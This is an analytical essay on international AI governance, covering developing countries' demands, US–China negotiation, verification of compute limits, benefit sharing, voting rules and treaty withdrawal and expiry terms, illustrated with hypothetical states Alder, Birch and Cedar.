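Most countries have neither a company like Mistral nor the money for a Gulf-style deal. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how shortages reinforce one another in these countries. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, universities lack advanced computers, and skilled researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Governments then have to adopt foreign systems built on foreign data, often under rules written elsewhere.

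Okolo and Raji want more resources and a real part in writing the rules. States' documents tend to be more specific about resources than about rule-making. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 prioritizes infrastructure, skills and research. In the same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In it, the Assembly also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which would help China as well.

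India made access a main theme of the AI summit it held in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, included a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked at the summit for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries. That would buy about 97,000 H100s at $31,000 each, less than a fifth of the chips the United Arab Emirates may import in a single year.

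The complaint about rules rests on a 2024 UN count of membership in seven leading international AI initiatives, cited in Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). The G7 states belonged to all seven, while about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN body that produced the count, adds that when the UN discussed AI that year, states had little interest in ambitious new institutions and even less money for them.

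The UN General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only civilian AI and ends in a summary by its two chairs, so small states can speak there but cannot use it to bind large ones. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members.

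China makes the most explicit demand for equality. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In July 2025, it published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) supports a system centred on the UN and argues that export controls have failed to contain AI and have made countries less willing to cooperate. A China-based organisation published the report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE.

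China's proposals would remove a disadvantage that China faces, so its commitment to equality is hard to judge. China has defended its privileged status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades. As host, it would also have some influence over an organisation in Shanghai, even if every member had one vote. Still, a poorer state might find the offer attractive because it combines technical help with a formal say in decisions.

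| Who is asking | Access | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Large purchases of chips | Good terms in their own deals |
| France, the EU and India in June 2026 | Reliable use of the best American models | Membership of a trusted group |
| African states | Infrastructure, training and research | A part in writing standards |
| China | An end to American chip controls | Equal rights for all states, under the UN |

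Better access would satisfy most of the first column without making states' duties equal. None of the UN resolutions calls for limits on the leading powers' training compute. Many poorer states complain that they have too little computing power, and an equal ceiling that reduced Alder's stock but gave Birch nothing would do little to address that complaint.

### Loss explains a good deal, and dependence explains more

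The Gulf states accepted unequal terms once those terms gave them chips, which suggests that they had objected mainly to the lack of chips rather than to the inequality itself. Chinese companies worked around the export controls. European politicians protested, and their governments put more effort into alternatives while still asking for access to the restricted technology.

Current losses explain less of the European and Chinese reactions. Poland objected to a ceiling it had not come close to reaching, allied leaders protested an order that also cut off Americans, and Beijing discouraged purchases that its own companies wanted to make. Wounded pride and fear that Washington would later cut off supplies could each explain all three reactions. Fear is the simpler explanation because it also accounts for the spending on domestic chips and models, whereas an insulted government might only have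 complained.

If governments mainly resent having a lower rank, only equal treaty terms would satisfy them. If they mainly fear a sudden cut-off, they might accept unequal terms that no single state could suddenly change. The American controls offered no such protection. The June order took effect at once, without consultation, compensation or a published appeal procedure, so it probably provoked more anger than negotiated unequal terms would have.

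Other differences suggest the opposite. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and the Diffusion Rule's ceilings never took effect. A compute treaty might hold some countries to lower limits than others for decades, and no government has yet had to tell its voters that it agreed to such terms.

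## Which terms could both the leading powers and other states accept?

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI, and China is unlikely to sign a treaty that preserves it. Most other governments have no frontier developers, so they would judge a treaty mainly by what they got for joining and whether a larger power could later take it away. They could therefore reject a deal that suits both Washington and Beijing.

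### Would China accept second place?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Such a threat works only if it would hurt China and if the United States would drop it once China signed. Chip controls are the obvious candidate, but they hurt China less than they once did. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* relays a Reuters report that by May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped. Beijing had told its firms to pause their orders. It was still asking for relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory before the September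 summit, which suggests that the United States has more leverage over components than over finished chips.

Broader trade pressure also has problems. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* judged that the American policy of pausing tariffs for 90 days at a time was losing credibility as leverage. China can also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

### The American case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without giving up the American lead. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. His plan has three steps:

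- Frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's CEO thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. America's lead over China determines how long American companies can spend on safety before China overtakes them, and he wants to keep it "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic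 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Chinese developers have recently been about seven months behind American ones. If the Americans stopped and the Chinese kept their usual speed, the lead would last about seven months, or 14 if the Americans worked at half speed. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States needs a larger lead or China's cooperation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which the company says would also help safety talks with Chinese experts. Anthropic would profit from such a lead, although that does not make the argument wrong.

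The technology analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as relayed in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has reported that Beijing sees limits proposed by Washington as a trap. In Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

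Under Goldstein and Salib's approach, China would have a reason to sign because the United States would stop throttling it in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, the United States cannot offer to lift them in return for China's agreement. The controls may still gain time, but the United States would have to offer China something else to persuade it to sign.

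The obvious exchange is for the United States to give China chips in return for safety commitments, since each has what the other wants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Washington should reject this exchange, as it did in 2024. One good reason is that the United States could not take the chips back if China broke its commitments. If the ten firms had bought all 750,000 H200s, together they could have completed a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 39 days, nearly as fast as Alder.

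Analysts also disagree about whether China would keep any serious commitment. A former American arms-control official argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that it has little willingness to do so. The Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful about talks on extreme risks, because a Shanghai laboratory now runs its own tests for them, with results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. A column in Jewish World Review reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety was about 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025. This increase shows that Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of what Xi would sign.

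How large a lead the United States needs also depends on how strong China is. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. If that is right, the United States could slow down for a while without first trying to widen its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) warns against the opposite extreme, a national project to gain unilateral control of AI, which it rates as high-risk for both war and loss of control.

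The United States and China could begin with smaller steps. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, a duty that applied equally to both sides and required neither to give up anything it wanted. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments define their urgent safety concerns and share research. Neither step would settle which country comes second, but both would give officials some practice before they try to settle it.

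### A joint pause with audited clusters

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, both countries declare their computing power, let auditors check their clusters and pause frontier development together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how such an audit could work:

1. Inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.
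2. The operator keeps a record of what the chips do.
3. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust.
4. The operator shows that the chip-hours it cannot account for are too few for a forbidden run.

The duty to pause is equal, but verifying the pause is much harder in a state with more chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Over 100 days, Birch's 50,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours, so its auditors could leave more than half of those hours unexplained and still rule out such a run. Alder's million chips provide 2.4 billion, so its auditors would have to account for more than 97%. If the treaty required auditors to account for the same percentage in both states, it would be either needlessly strict for Birch or too loose for Alder.

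Alder could reduce this burden by limiting the connections between its chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Many of Alder's chips could then keep serving customers during the pause, but the groups could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

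During a joint pause, Alder could use the stronger models it already has to improve its methods. Birch could buy chips and catch up, which in Gan's model makes the pause harder to keep. Either could also spread a secret training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart think distributed training could make clusters of about 5,000 chips a problem, so auditors might have to visit many ordinary data centres.

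### Inspecting mainly the leader

MIRI's verification researchers have also sketched a scenario in which most inspections take place in the United States. Both countries would still accept a limit on training, but the one with more computing power would have to prove more.

The arrangement makes some sense while China has few chips. American intelligence would probably find a Chinese site with 10,000 H100s, by MIRI's own estimate, and a hidden site of that size would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But five such sites working together would need only 579 days, and better algorithms would shorten both times. The United States would therefore need the right to demand inspections in China once China's stock of chips reached a certain level. The treaty should set that level in advance, because otherwise China could refuse the inspections.

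Inspecting the United States more than China would address China's complaint that safety is a pretext for holding it back. But China could exploit the arrangement by learning American training methods or by building where nobody inspected. The US Senate would probably object, since in 1972 it disliked even the appearance of a lower limit for the United States. In return, the United States would presumably want a longer pause or a formal promise of later inspections.

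### Two signatures on every chip

A treaty could also use hardware that requires each side's consent. Aarne and Petrie have proposed security processors that would check whether an AI chip was following agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each supply one processor, and the device would lock if their results differed. Each bloc could also build one of two enclosures around the mechanism, so that neither could tamper with it alone. Security might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

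Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that states could update. A fixed group of approvers might have to agree to each update, or a large majority might be enough. Suppose each set of rules expired after six months and both Alder and Birch had to sign the next one. Their vetoes would be formally equal, but what happened if nobody signed would largely decide who could exploit them:

| If the rules expire | Immediate effect | Who gains by refusing to sign? |
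|---|---|---|
| All AI chips stop | Alder loses the use of 1,000,000 chips and Birch of 50,000 | Birch, because Alder has more to lose |
| Chips run under basic rules that forbid large training runs | Ordinary use continues, and so does the limit | Whoever is content with the limit |
| Chips become unrestricted | Alder can finish a forbidden run in 29 days and Birch in 579 | Alder |

The middle option is the safest because neither side could use its veto to shut down the other's hospitals or escape the limit. Aarne and Petrie include a similar fallback, a baseline set of rules that would also serve as a bill of rights for the chips' owners.

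Chips could also guarantee a balance of power, for instance by letting Alder train with at most twice as much compute as Birch. Negotiators would have to tie Alder's limit to Birch's allowance rather than its actual use, because otherwise Birch could hold Alder back by not training.

Other countries could trust chips with two processors as long as the two blocs did not collude. That condition is a serious weakness for them, because the United States and China could agree to tighten the rules for everyone else. Requiring a third signature, from a representative whom the other states elect, would prevent this. It would also let that representative block an urgent update, so the leading powers might insist on a time limit for objections.

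### What other states could receive

Benefit sharing means that the states with frontier AI give the others some of what it produces. The forms differ most in how quickly a leading power could take them back:

- Online access to a model can end within hours, as it did for Anthropic's users in June 2026.
- Money usually lasts until the next budget.
- Chips stay in the country but become outdated within a few years, and a chip with a foreign operating licence may stop working when the licence ends.
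- A copy of a model on locked chips also stays, though better models may gradually make it less useful.

Guaranteed access to existing models would be fairly cheap for the owner, since copying a file costs almost nothing. Suppose a third state, Cedar, has 1,000 H100-equivalents. If each copy of a model needs eight, Cedar could run 125 copies in its own ministries and universities. The guarantee should set the price of access and a notice period for any suspension. It should also cover later models, because Alder could otherwise meet its obligation by supplying only an outdated one.

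The main objection is that each copy of a model held abroad gives thieves another target. Aarne and Petrie warn that someone might extract a powerful model by breaking into a single device. They suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 0.1% chance of detecting a single compromised device. A leading power could reasonably refuse to distribute a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It could instead offer a safer version, or keep copies at a few guarded regional centres that several states run together.

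### Who would have a vote?

A state that receives benefits without a vote depends on the generosity of those who decide. Some countries might accept that for a good enough price, but others, such as India, probably would not. The choice is wider than one vote for each state or a veto for the two leading powers. Suppose the United States has 75% of the chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, roughly the shares in the 2025 dataset of large clusters:

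| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision? |
|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | A majority of states, even against both leading powers |
| Votes in proportion to chips, more than 50% needed | The United States alone |
| Votes in proportion to chips, 80% needed | The United States with either China or states holding half of the remaining chips |
| Votes in proportion to chips, 90% needed | The United States and China, without anyone else |
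| Consent of both leading powers and a majority of the rest | No group can decide without the others |

Raising the requirement from 80% to 90% means that small states' votes cannot change the outcome, although the higher threshold appears to protect them. The last rule resembles the double majority in the Montreal Protocol's fund. Unlike the two-member council in the MIRI agreement, it would stop the United States and China from relaxing the limits for themselves.

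Three groups with a veto could also block everything, so the veto shouldn't apply to every decision. It suits a proposal to raise the training limit, because the existing limit continues if the vote fails. It would work poorly for inspections, since the state under suspicion could prevent them. A third of the members could instead have the right to order an inspection, perhaps with a yearly maximum to stop them from harassing a rival.

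The leading powers would make real concessions under these rules. They might accept a general vote on limits and inspections more easily if they kept control of inspectors' access to military secrets. They would also want assurance that other states could not keep voting themselves larger benefits, so the treaty should fix the amounts in advance.

### Could a state change class?

If a treaty let some states train larger models, the others would want a way to join them. The NPT offers none, because a state had to explode a bomb before 1967. An AI treaty could instead use the same conditions for everyone, such as:

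- protection of models against theft by other states
- permanent foreign inspectors in the laboratory
- an independent regulator with the power to stop a training run
- no serious violation in the previous five years

The conditions for a higher compute limit should not include having already trained a frontier model, since only the current leaders would qualify. The conditions should also apply to those leaders, so that the United States or China would lose its higher limit after a serious violation. Otherwise, only newcomers would have to meet them. Both countries would probably resist this rule, but it would be much easier to defend to other governments than a permanent list of states allowed the higher limit.

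Open criteria could let the number of supervised laboratories grow, which is a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance of at least one such accident in five years is then about 10% with two laboratories and about 40% with ten. The 1% is invented, but adding laboratories is dangerous whenever each one carries a serious risk.

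A treaty could admit new states without adding laboratories. States that met the conditions could send staff to an existing site, share its results and vote on which models it trained. This would give France or India higher status with little extra danger. It would not satisfy a government that wanted a laboratory at home, and the host state could still seize the building. A treaty could make seizure less dangerous by encrypting the site's files with keys held by several members.

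### Would the benefits still arrive?

States usually have the most bargaining power before they sign. Suppose Cedar would lose 6 a year for ten years by giving up its own training programme and its trade with non-members, and would gain 10 a year from access to Alder's models. If access begins at once and Cedar can leave when access stops, Cedar risks little. If access begins after two years, Cedar would gain at most 80 and lose 60, so it should sign only if it thinks Alder is at least 75% likely to deliver. If access begins after five years, Cedar would gain at most 50, so it should refuse even if it is certain that Alder will deliver.

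Leaving the agreement protects Cedar from further burdens, but it may not worry Alder, because Cedar would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with its 1,000 chips. Cedar's best threat would be to host a data centre for someone with more chips. The Netherlands has much more lasting bargaining power, because other members would still need ASML's machines after it signed. South Korea has similar power through its memory chips, and the Gulf states have money to invest.

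Smaller states also benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China, since each can offer what the other withholds. A treaty between the two could end that competition. If they agreed on who could buy chips and which models to share, a state that disliked the terms would have no other supplier. Although such a treaty would make the world safer, it would also make promises to small states less reliable.

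Early delivery would protect Cedar best. Alder could supply locked copies of its models when Cedar registered its clusters, and put several years of payments in a fund that Alder did not control. The treaty also needs a penalty for later failures. It could automatically lower Alder's training limit until Alder paid, rather than release Cedar from the ban. This would penalize Alder without making a dangerous model more likely. Alder might ignore the lower limit, but it would then be openly violating the treaty rather than just disappointing a small partner.

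### Leaving early

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys exit terms in eight arms-control and environmental regimes. These terms deal mainly with states that want to leave before an agreement has achieved its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice of withdrawal, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that gives notice stays bound while it is fighting a war.

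An equal right to leave a treaty can benefit the stronger party more. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let either the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests". In 2002, the United States used this clause to leave, saying the treaty stopped it from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states. Russia had the same right but much less money to spend on missile defence.

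Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the treaty that has enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

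Four months' notice would protect Birch much less if Alder were the one leaving. Alder could finish a forbidden run 29 days after its notice ended, or 149 days after giving it. Even if Alder's notice freed Birch from the limit at once, Birch would need 579 days with its present chips. For both to finish at the same time, either Birch would need about 194,000 chips from the first day or Alder would have to give 550 days' notice. A fair clause could therefore require longer notice from states with more chips, although that would also slow Alder's response to a dangerous outsider. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI.

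### Whom does an expiry date favour?

Finke proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which states could safely raise the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. He warns that developers who expected the treaty to end would use the remaining time to prepare.

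If chip stocks stayed as they are, an expiry date would favour Alder. It could finish a forbidden model within a month of the treaty's expiry, so it could demand concessions from Birch in return for an extension. If the treaty had brought both states to 200,000 chips, each would need 145 days and neither would have this advantage.

A state that is behind but catching up may prefer a short treaty. If China's chip industry kept improving, China could expect to negotiate from a stronger position in five years. The United States would then do better to seek a long agreement now, while its lead is large. But American officials who thought the lead would grow might also want a short one. The two governments could therefore agree on an expiry date because they held conflicting forecasts, each expecting its own relative position to improve.

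The threat of letting a treaty expire gives states with few chips less leverage than it gave the non-nuclear members of the NPT in 1995, several of which could have built bombs. If an AI treaty lapsed, Cedar still couldn't train a frontier model, while Alder could. Cedar might therefore gain little bargaining power from a vote on regular renewal.

A safer treaty would let the unequal terms expire but keep the limit on dangerous training. Suppose Alder began with 500,000 chips and Birch with an allowance of 100,000, and the treaty moved both towards 200,000 in yearly steps over ten years. Alder could keep its higher number longer only if Birch and a majority of the other states agreed. Birch would have a date for equality, and Alder would have time to see whether inspections worked before it gave up most of its advantage. Because Alder could still leave halfway through, inspectors would need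 to confirm at each reduction that the surplus chips were gone before Birch gave anything in return.
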